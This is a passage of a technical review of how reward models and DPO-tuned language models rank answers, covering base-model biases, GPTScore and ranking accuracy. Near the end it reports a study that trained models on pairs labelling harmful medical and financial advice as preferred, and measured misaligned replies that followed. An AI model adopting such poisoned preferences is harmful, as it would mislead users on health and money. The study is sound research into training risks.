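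In practice the raw ratio gives too much importance to rare tokens. Suppose "freedom" has a probability of 10% under the first model and 50% under the second, while a fragment of computer code goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.6 for "freedom" and 6.9 for the fragment, although neither model would ever give the fragment as an answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply by the average of the two probabilities, p under the first model and q under the second:

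weighted score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.48, and the fragment scores about three billionths. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and checked whether comparing it with the original would recover those words. The weighted score ranked all ten at the top. Weighting by the second model's probability alone worked equally well, but when the weight is the average of the two models' probabilities, swapping the models reverses the ranking.

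They then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, both instruction-tuned, on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks that Gemma uses for bold type. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. This makes model size an unlikely explanation for the difference between the published reward models. The gap mostly grew with size, but that is harder to interpret because the weighted score rises when a model concentrates its probability on one answer, and the larger models may simply have done this more.

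### Training on identical pairs

In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models that differed only in their starting model. They began with the same two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss and settings. Each run made two passes through its data, with 16 pairs per step. In one comparison, both models trained on an early Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs. In others, they trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive search on each.

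In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four snapshots and then levelled off without closing. The fourth snapshot came after about 64,000 pairs, before the first pass was over, so the second pass did little to bring the models together. On the words whose scores changed most, training on the shared data moved each model towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

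The gaps were smaller after training on more pairs, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Some well-known datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, are less than half that size. But larger datasets also meant longer training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of more training. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might further reduce the base model's influence.

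The figure of 100,000 does not carry over to other model families either. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the resulting reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the others did not shrink during the Skywork run, and a gap remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The researchers also found a striking gap between two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, whose developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers had added a training term that preserves the model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

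Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in chat models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, with either DPO or reinforcement learning. They then asked the models what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake, and estimated from the answers how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The dataset shifted both families but generally didn't make them converge, except that under reinforcement learning all the models ended up with a similar balance between how informative and how kind a speaker would want to appear.

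Preference training does remove some differences between base models. *Prefix bias* is a change in a reward model's preferences caused by a short phrase at the start of the prompt. According to *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), each starting model had a distinct pattern of this bias, but the patterns became similar after reward training, which suggests that most of the final bias came from the training. The results may be compatible if training overwrites the preferences that the pairs often test and leaves roughly unchanged those that few pairs test, such as whether freedom is better than love.

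### Which family is closer to people

When two reward models trained on the same choices disagree, at least one must differ from the people who made those choices, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and pick the one they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons.

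The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between the reward models and the website's users, and 0.55 between one reward model and another. Ignoring ties, a reward model ordered about 64% of pairs as the users did and about 78% as another reward model did. The users' top item was "Universe", which the models placed 320th on average. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first. Whichever family they came from, the reward models agreed more with one another than with these users. However, the users were not the labellers, and they saw pictures and gave personal opinions, so their ranking isn't the one the models had learned to predict.

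### Ordinary answers

Most preference pairs contain much longer answers than "love" or "freedom", so a reward model may have learned little from them about how to score one-word answers. The leanings it shows on those answers could fade when it has facts, reasoning and advice to judge. In 2025, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of two and three tokens and found similar themes. But they ran those searches on only a Gemma-based model, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between model families persists in longer answers.

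There is better evidence that the starting model has some effect on judgments of longer answers. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google model, that differed only in their random seed, then built reward models on each using the same preference data. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries or chat replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. We should therefore expect some disagreement between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model even if Meta and Google had used identical data. But random variation between seeds doesn't easily explain why "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings.

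*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on full-length answers. In most categories, they had to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers trained reward models from several starting models on the same combination of two preference datasets. These are the scores of the best Llama- and Qwen-based reward models.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
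|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| Staying on topic | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| Questions with several right answers | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| Average | 72.8 | 73.3 |

The averages are almost the same, but four of the six categories differ by nine points or more. Part of this difference may come from the training settings, which Malik and colleagues chose separately for each model, but Qwen's advantage in mathematics matches its strength as a chat model. Reward models trained from instruction-tuned models scored higher than those trained from base models, by 72.8 to 64.9 for Llama and 73.3 to 68.2 for Qwen. OpenAI had seen no such benefit with GPT-3, though these later models had much more post-training and the test mainly measures correctness rather than preference.

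Malik and colleagues also had reward models rank answers from eight chat models to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly favoured answers written by their own starting model or its relatives, even when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that current reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, and that a simple correction to the reward model's internal state did not remove this bias. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several recent ones marked them down, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to recent developers' efforts to remove the preference for long answers from their data, so for length, the preference data seem to matter more than the starting model.

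None of these experiments measured whether Llama-based reward models favour independence over relationships in ordinary advice. But they do show that the choice of starting model affects what a reward model rewards. A leaderboard score is a poor guide to that choice. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chat model, those built on a different model family from the chat model often failed to improve it, even when they had scored well on the benchmark. The researchers advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of using the finished weights.

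## Two GPT-3 models as scorers of text, with and without reinforcement learning

A reward model needs thousands of human choices before it can score anything. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, tried to do without them by using an ordinary language model's likelihood score, with a prompt that named the quality they wanted to measure. They tested 19 models on dialogue, summaries, translations and short descriptions of restaurants, including two large OpenAI models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 (001 and 003 from here on). OpenAI had tuned 003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it was often the worse evaluator. This was an early sign that training a model to write what people like may not make it better at recognising it.

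### Scoring a text by its probability

The score is a weighted sum of log probabilities:

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σ w_t × ln p(h_t | h_1 … h_(t−1), T(d, a, S))

Here h is the text to be judged and h_t is its t-th token. The template T combines a description of the task (d), a definition of the quality (a) and the source text (S) into one prompt. The weight w_t is the same for every token, so with a weight of 1 the score is the logarithm of the text's probability.

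The prompt for scoring a summary's fluency starts with "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text:" and continues with the article, the abbreviation "Tl;dr" and the summary. Only the summary's tokens count towards the score. For example, if the three words of the summary "Rates rose again" get probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, their logarithms add up to −3.2. If the words of "Rates again rose" get 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the total is −5.1, so the first summary ranks higher.

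On two summarisation datasets, naming the quality raised the models' average correlation with human ratings by only about one to two and a half points out of 100. Most of the score therefore came from how probable the text was as a summary of any kind.

### The two models task by task

Fu and colleagues measured each evaluator by the Spearman correlation between its scores and people's ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlations reported here are averages for prompts that named the quality being scored but contained no worked examples.

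| Texts scored | 001 | 003 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogues, ten qualities | 54.3 | 13.5 |
| Single dialogue turns, eight qualities | 38.3 | 32.8 |
| Restaurant descriptions, three qualities in two datasets | 31.9 | 29.0 |
| News summaries from the Newsroom dataset, four qualities | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Chinese–English translations, three qualities | 22.5 | 27.3 |

The gap on whole dialogues is by far the largest, although the paper's text attributes it to single turns and its table shows the reverse. The older model's scores correlated better with people's ratings on all ten qualities. The newer model's correlations were negative on two of them, and their average was lower than the 25.3 of text-ada-001, which has 350 million parameters compared with the newer model's 175 billion. The dataset has only 124 conversations, so a single correlation could easily be off by nine points, but chance is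 unlikely to explain an average gap of 41.

The 5.5-point gap on single turns is much less secure, although 001 was ahead on seven of the eight qualities. Rewording the question could change a model's correlation with people's scores by more than 5.5 points. When Fu and colleagues asked text-curie-001, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, whether a response was interesting, the correlation was 30.8. It rose to 48.6 when they asked whether it was an interesting response that was also specific and engaging. That is close to the 50.1 that 001 reached with the simpler question. On that same question, 003 reached 22.4.

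On restaurant descriptions, 001 did better than 003 in 13 of 18 comparisons, counting each combination of quality, dataset and prompt type separately. For summaries, Fu and colleagues report that 003 was significantly better over four datasets. Its advantage on Newsroom was small, at most three points for any quality, and 001 did slightly better on a separate test of factual accuracy.

text-curie-001 judged translations about as well as either larger model, so there was little reason to pay for one of them. Which of the two larger models did better depended on the prompt. Adding a few worked examples raised text-davinci-001's average from 22.5 to 29.0 but text-davinci-003's only from 27.3 to 27.9, which put the older model ahead.

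Fu and colleagues call 003 inferior "in the majority of the evaluation settings". This is correct as a count, since 001 was ahead in 34 of 45 comparisons on dialogue, restaurant descriptions and translation, and would keep a narrow majority even if 003 had won all 20 comparisons on summaries. But half of those 34 wins come from dialogue, where the same conversations were rated on several related qualities. A fairer summary is that 003 was much worse at judging whole dialogues, somewhat worse on restaurant descriptions, and about as good or better on summaries and translations.

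### What else differed between the models

OpenAI used human feedback to train both 001 and 003, although Fu and colleagues describe 003 as the model "tuned based on human feedback". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for its customers. According to a footnote, these models were trained on the same feedback data as the models in the research paper, but by a "similar but slightly different" method. Many people missed the footnote and assumed that the method was RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected this assumption about both 001 and its successor, text-davinci-002.

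OpenAI then published a list of its models and their training methods. According to a reader who quoted the list in the discussion of that post, OpenAI trained 002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on models' answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The post places 001 in the same group. OpenAI trained 003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, according to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* by Scale AI, the company that supplied the human feedback. So 001 learned to copy answers that people had written or rated highly, while 003 also wrote its own answers and learned from their scores.

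The two models also had different base models. OpenAI built 001 on the original GPT-3. In reply to *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (Machida, 2023), a Microsoft moderator quoted OpenAI's list, which describes 002 as based on code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 base model, and 003 as an improvement on 002. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

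The difference in base models is a serious problem for any conclusion about reinforcement learning. Reward models keep some of their base model's biases even after training on identical choices, and a likelihood score depends on the base model even more directly. If the GPT-3.5 base was better at predicting text, that may explain 003's advantage on summaries, and later training may have done more damage than the table suggests. If training on code made the base worse at following conversations, some of the loss on dialogue may have nothing to do with human feedback. The comparison can't separate these possibilities.

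Fu and colleagues did not test 002, which would have been a better comparison for 003 because both belong to the GPT-3.5 series. Even that comparison would not have completely isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models.

### How reinforcement learning could spoil the score

Reinforcement learning could still plausibly make a likelihood score worse. As answers in the style that the reward model scores highly become more probable, answers in other styles must become less probable. The model then writes in those other styles less often, so it has fewer chances to be rewarded for them. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this feedback loop because its examples do not depend on what the model writes. Reinforcement learning can therefore concentrate the model's probability on one way of answering, so that a good text in another style gets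 a low score.

The formula given earlier for the ideal outcome of RLHF shows how strong the effect can be. Apart from a term shared by every answer to the prompt, an answer's new likelihood score is its old one plus the reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally assigned equal probability to two summaries of an article, one in full sentences and one in the clipped style of a headline. The reward model scores the full sentences one point higher, which means it predicts that labellers will prefer them 73% of the time. With β at 0.25, training opens a gap of 4 between the summaries' likelihood scores, making the one in full sentences e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the other. Even if people rating the summaries for factual accuracy think the headline version slightly better, the tuned model will still rank it lower.

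But under the formula, training adds the reward to the score, so if the reward agrees with the ratings, the tuned model should rank texts better than before. Concentration alone, which makes probable answers more probable and improbable ones less so, would not change their order or a Spearman correlation computed among answers to one prompt. The ranking can get worse when the reward model favours something the raters were not asked about, or when training departs from the ideal.

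Length is one possible explanation. Scale AI gave 002 and 003 identical prompts and found that 003's answers were about 65% longer. When asked for a one-sentence summary, 003 wrote 42 words on average and 002 wrote 23. The shortest summary from 003 had 32 words, and the shortest from 002 had 12. Since none of 003's summaries ended before the 32nd word, the model probably assigns a low probability to a full stop after the 12th, however good the sentence is. People may still like what 003 writes. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Jan Leike described 003 as scoring higher on human preference ratings without being "fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

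The results by task do not fit this explanation well. It should apply most clearly to summaries, because the evaluator scores the whole text and various other systems wrote the summaries, but 003 did significantly better than 001 on this task. For translations and restaurant descriptions, the prompts asked for a paraphrase of a reference text, which gives the model a style to follow and should weaken the effect. The restaurant results fit better than the others, because 001 was ahead in all six comparisons of how natural the descriptions sounded.

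Dialogue has the largest gap but hardly tests the explanation. Fu and colleagues turned that task into a question with two options, such as whether the AI's responses were interesting, "(a) Yes" or "(b) No", followed by the conversation and the answer "Yes". The model seems to have scored this answer rather than the conversation. If so, the method was closer to prompting the model for a verdict and using the verdict's probability as the score, and a low probability for the conversation's style would not directly lower that score.

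A preference for a certain form of answer might still have done so. Suppose that 003 is 90% sure that one conversation is interesting, but puts 85% on "(a) Yes" and only 5% on a bare "Yes". It is only 60% sure about another conversation, but puts 40% on "(a) Yes" and 20% on "Yes". The second conversation gets the higher score, even though 003 is less sure that it is interesting. The way Fu and colleagues computed the correlation would make this worse. In the other tasks they ranked the outputs for each source text separately, but for dialogue they pooled all the conversations, so anything that changed the probability of "Yes" from one conversation to the next directly affected the ranking.

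Another result from Scale AI makes it less likely that 003 could not judge what it read. Without examples in the prompt, 003 was over 30% more accurate than 002 at labelling 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples, 003 was slightly less accurate than 002, at 87.2% against 91.6%, and less accurate than it had been without them. Examples also helped 003 much less than 001 with translations. A model with its probability concentrated on one style might be slow to adapt to the style of the examples. The evidence for this is weak at best, because examples helped both models by about the same amount on restaurant descriptions.

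Concentration can also arise without reinforcement learning. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* discusses 002's tendency to return to the same few answers where many would do. Its author had first blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI had not used it on that model. The same tendency does seem to appear in models trained with RLHF, so at least two methods can produce it. The two may be linked. Leike said that the highly rated answers used for fine-tuning came from "a mix of previously trained models", and if some of those had been through RLHF, fine-tuning may have copied the tendency from them. Either way, 001 probably had some of this concentration too. Concentration could therefore explain 001's advantage only if 003 had more of it, which Fu and colleagues did not measure.

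One reader of that post proposed settling the matter by comparing the original GPT-3 model with 002 and 003 on a range of tasks. Another replied that outsiders could not tell what data OpenAI had trained its models on, and that researchers would need to train their own models by several methods on known data. Researchers could later test likelihood rankings on the same base model before and after preference training, because developers released open models in both versions.

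## Whether preference-tuned models give preferred answers higher probability

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) compared open models from before and after preference training. They found that, contrary to a common belief, the training mostly does not make the answers people prefer more probable than the ones they reject.

### Ranking accuracy before and after tuning

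Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which a model gives the answer people preferred at least as high a probability as the one they rejected. Chen and colleagues calculated it for more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using up to 1,000 examples from each. They calculated it both with the probability of the whole answer and with length normalisation, which averages over the answer's tokens.

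The results below are for AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. They leave out pairs on which the raters tied.

| Model, before → after | Length-normalised | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B Chat | 53.0% → 53.4% | 42.1% → 40.2% |
| Gemma 7B → Gemma 7B IT | 53.6% → 55.6% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| Tülu 2 7B → Tülu 2 7B DPO | 53.2% → 53.4% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT → Zephyr 7B DPO | 54.5% → 54.3% | 41.5% → 42.1% |

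The comparison covers all of post-training for Llama and Gemma but only DPO for Tülu and Zephyr. No figure changed by more than two percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. In their summary, Chen and colleagues report that the four chat models ranked the preferred answer higher in 53% to 54% of pairs with length normalisation, only slightly better than chance, and in 40% to 42% without it. The numbers for Gemma differ slightly. The figures without normalisation are below 50% mainly because people usually preferred the longer answer, and longer answers have lower probabilities.

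Most of the other datasets gave similar results. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, every model scored between 49% and 53% with length normalisation. On UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, none reached the 4.2% expected by chance. The exception was a synthetic dataset on which most models scored around 90% or more. Tuning does not explain the high scores, since Llama 2 scored 94% before tuning and 95% after, while Gemma fell from 93% to 57%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

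### What perfect training would achieve

The low scores would be less surprising if DPO had some other aim, but its loss seems designed to raise them. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) / π(l)) − ln(π_ref(w) / π_ref(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π is a probability under the model being trained, π_ref is a probability under the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty, as before. The shift, in square brackets, is how far training has moved the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with β times the shift in place of the difference between two reward scores.

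Let a be the share of raters who prefer w. A perfectly trained model would predict this share exactly, which requires β times the shift to equal ln(a / (1 − a)). Dividing by β and undoing the logarithm gives

π*(w) / π*(l) = π_ref(w) / π_ref(l) × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

where π* is a probability under the perfectly trained model. Perfect RLHF leads to the same formula.

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10. If 80% of raters prefer w, training multiplies the ratio of w's probability to l's by 4¹⁰, or about one million. If 60% prefer it, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A reference model might make w a hundred times less probable than l. Agreement of 80% would then make w about ten thousand times more probable than l, but agreement of 60% would only bring the ratio to 58 to 100, so even a perfectly trained model would rank the pair wrongly. A stronger penalty makes correction harder,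 since with β at 1, agreement of 80% multiplies the ratio by only four.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that when preferences do not fit, a larger model cannot remove the resulting error. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry requires 84% to prefer A to C. If only 70% do, majorities still rank A above B above C, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages.

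Chen and colleagues used the formula to estimate how well the four chat models could have ranked the AlpacaFarm pairs. They tried values of β from 0.01 to 10, and for most models the median estimate was between 93% and 99%. They concluded that real models fall 19 to 59 percentage points short of the ideal. But some of these estimates look too high. With β at 10, even a unanimous vote, which they counted as odds of about 1,000 to 1, only doubles the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Zephyr's starting model ranked only about 42% of the pairs correctly, yet their whole-answer estimate for Zephyr is at least 90% at every β. Doubling the ratio could raise 42% to 90% only if the two answers were almost equally probable in nearly half of the pairs, and whole answers of different lengths are rarely that close in probability.

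A later estimate is far lower. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated that perfect training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1 would still leave 45.5% of pairs in the wrong order. The log ratio of the two answers' probabilities had a standard deviation of about 47 in this model, which corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁰, so even a factor of one million is small by comparison.

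This estimate is probably too pessimistic. The average correction in Yang and colleagues' calculation was only 0.20 on the logarithmic scale, which implies that only about 50.5% of raters would prefer the better answer in a typical pair. People usually agree more than that. If raters instead split 80 to 20 on every pair, and the logarithms followed a bell curve, perfect training would put about two-thirds of the pairs in the right order. Under those assumptions, much of the gap that Chen and colleagues attributed to imperfect training comes from the penalty, which ties the model to a reference model that ranks poorly.

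### Why training rarely reverses the order

Imperfect training still accounts for part of the gap. At the start, the model is identical to its reference model, so the shift is zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair, whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is no more than −ln σ(βc), where c is the logarithm of π_ref(l) / π_ref(w). The value of c is positive when the reference model ranks the pair incorrectly.

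If β is 0.1 and the rejected answer starts out a hundred times more probable than the preferred one, training can easily reach the loss of 0.49 needed to correct the error. Correcting an error of one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' measurements requires a loss of 0.009. A loss of 0.1 on such a pair would look like excellent progress, but the rejected answer would still be tens of billions of times more probable.

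The training signal also fades before the order of the two answers changes. A pair's influence on the weights is proportional to σ(−β × shift), which starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.1 by the time the loss reaches 0.1. Because this factor depends only on the shift, a pair that the reference model ranked badly wrong has no more influence than one it ranked correctly, provided both have shifted by the same amount.

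Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model widened the gap between the two answers in pairs it already ranked correctly. When the loss on unseen pairs reached its lowest point, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked incorrectly, and had unlearned some correct rankings. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

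The pairs that were hardest to correct had much longer answers, while in the easy pairs the preferred answer was more clearly better. HH-RLHF is noisy, so some of the uncorrected rankings may have been reasonable. But the theorem, unlike noise, explains why the loss decreased on pairs that stayed in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues also tested instruction tuning, the stage before preference tuning. They tuned several base models on the preferred answers alone, and ranking accuracy barely rose. This did not surprise them, because the training did not show how the preferred answer compares with the rejected one.

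### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs on which training has raised the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, compared with the reference model. A pair whose ratio goes from 1:100 to 58:100 counts as correct by this measure but wrong by ranking accuracy, because the rejected answer is still more probable. In the Pythia run, the ratio rose on average even among the pairs that remained in the wrong order, so reward accuracy would have been much higher than ranking accuracy.

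Wills and colleagues show that if DPO's loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, reward accuracy is within √(2ε) of its maximum. With an excess loss of 0.005, for example, reward accuracy is at most ten percentage points below its maximum. They point out that no such bound follows for how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

RewardBench scores DPO-trained models by reward accuracy, which requires running both the tuned model and its reference model and subtracting the reference model's log probability from the tuned model's. A researcher who evaluates answers using only the tuned model's probabilities, as GPTScore does, may get rankings close to chance from a model that places high on the RewardBench leaderboard.

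Even with the subtraction, a DPO-style model is usually a weaker evaluator than an ordinary reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six starting models, with the same data and loss (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). The ordinary reward models tended to be more accurate on new answers like those in training, and on answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, the DPO-style models did as well or better. The researchers argue that the difference arises because the DPO-style score depends on the particular tokens in an answer. Raising the probability of one answer may not raise the probability of another that means the same in different words, and can even lower it.

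They also tested whether a model must be able to write good answers to score them well. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training on correct and incorrect routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, as measured by reward accuracy, but never produced a correct route itself. Training had only needed to raise the probability of correct routes relative to its starting value, which was extremely low.

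### Why better writing and better ranking part ways

Developers usually judge preference training by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to another model's. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and tracked its win rate, with GPT-4 judging 500 of its answers, alongside its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer higher probability. Both rose at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on unseen pairs was still improving.

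They then varied how strongly the reference model's probabilities counted in the loss. When the influence was strong, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. When it was weak, the model was freer to fit the pairs, and its win rate fell as its ranking accuracy improved.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge because ranking accuracy measures how the model ranks two existing answers, while win rate depends on everything the model might write. Early in training, changes that make the preferred answer more probable probably make similar answers more probable too, so the writing improves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the measures diverge later because the model can widen the gap between the two answers in ways that weaken its general ability to write.

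The loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start at 2%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 1% and the rejected answer to 0.1%. The ratio improves tenfold and the loss falls, but the model is less likely to write either answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but can be disastrous if it goes to answers with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports sharp falls for both answers on both training and test data, and identifies the similarity between the answers as an important cause. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the rejected answer can dominate training, because pushing its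 probability towards zero lowers the loss whatever happens to the preferred one.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. People slightly prefer A to B and greatly prefer both to C. The reference model writes only A and B, so the training pairs never include C. A model can still lower the loss while moving nearly all its probability to C, as long as A becomes more probable relative to B. That model would rank the training pair correctly but almost always write C, the worst answer.

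### New objectives

One remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer's probability falls below its level in the reference model. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model whose developers adopted this method after also trying ordinary RLHF. According to the report, the method helps most when the two answers differ by only a few words.

SimPO, an objective from 2024, drops the reference model. It compares the two answers' average log probabilities per token and requires the preferred answer's to be higher by a fixed margin, so it directly trains length-normalised ranking accuracy. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, adapt the margin to each pair, making it large for pairs the model ranks wrongly and zero for pairs it already ranks correctly. They report that both ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's answers improved.

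Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, drew the opposite lesson from Chen and colleagues' results. Since DPO seldom corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly, they reduced the weight of those pairs and concentrated on the ones it already ranked correctly. On AlpacaEval 2, where a chat model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%. Emphasising the wrong pairs instead gave worse results than DPO. But that version also halved the weight of every pair at the start of training, whereas the version favouring correct pairs changed the weights only slightly. The worse results may therefore be weak evidence against trying to correct wrong pairs.

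Yang and colleagues returned to correcting the order, with an objective that adds a margin calculated from the reference model's probabilities. Their method scored 26.6% on the same benchmark, compared with 25.1% for DPO. DPO had scored 48.2% in the FocalPO experiment, which used the same starting model and training data. Other differences between the two teams' setups evidently affected the score far more than a new objective, which added only one or two points.

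In a second, more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the reference model by training it on the rejected answers from a fifth of the data, then applied each method to the rest. DPO's win rate was 17.2%, and their method's was 27.6%. DPO moved many pairs closer to the correct order but not quite far enough, as the theory predicts. With the new margin, most of these pairs ended up in the correct order. So a reference model's ranking errors can harm what the tuned model writes, at least when those errors are severe.

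### Pairs that differ in one consistent way

Recent experiments show that DPO can change likelihood rankings substantially when the preferred answers have something in common. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) wanted models to favour answers supported by the supplied documents, and to favour declining to answer when the documents were insufficient. The likelihood scores of 14 instruction-tuned models were barely better than chance on a general test of this, partly because most of the models scored short answers higher. Training with DPO on suitable pairs improved accuracy on the team's legal benchmark by up to 25.6 points, and the best results required balancing answer lengths in the training data. Language models labelled the legal pairs, so the gain shows that DPO can make likelihood rankings follow a rule, but it doesn't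 show that the rankings came closer to people's own choices.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) made 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful advice on either medicine or finance and labelled the harmful advice as preferred. They used the same pairs for DPO, for instruction tuning on the harmful answers alone, and for further training of two Skywork reward models. They then tested all the resulting models on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice. The table gives the share of pairs in which the harmful answer had the higher length-normalised likelihood, for the chat models, or the higher score, for the reward models.

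| Starting model, training topic | Before | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The "before" column applies only to the chat models. The reward models started at or near zero, so they moved further than any chat model despite their earlier training on 26 million pairs. DPO reversed the order on many pairs for Llama but on few for Qwen, so its effect depends heavily on the starting model even with identical data. For Qwen, copying the harmful answers changed the rankings more than DPO did. Chen and colleagues saw almost no effect from copying preferred answers, perhaps because the answers in their general-purpose data shared no single trait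 that a model could learn.

Puri and Prakash also had the tuned models answer open-ended questions. Instruction tuning led to harmful or otherwise misaligned replies in 1.2% to 8% of cases. After DPO, none of 800 replies were misaligned, even though DPO had made Llama assign a higher probability to the harmful advice in at least about two-thirds of the test pairs.

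## Asking models for a verdict, before and after tuning

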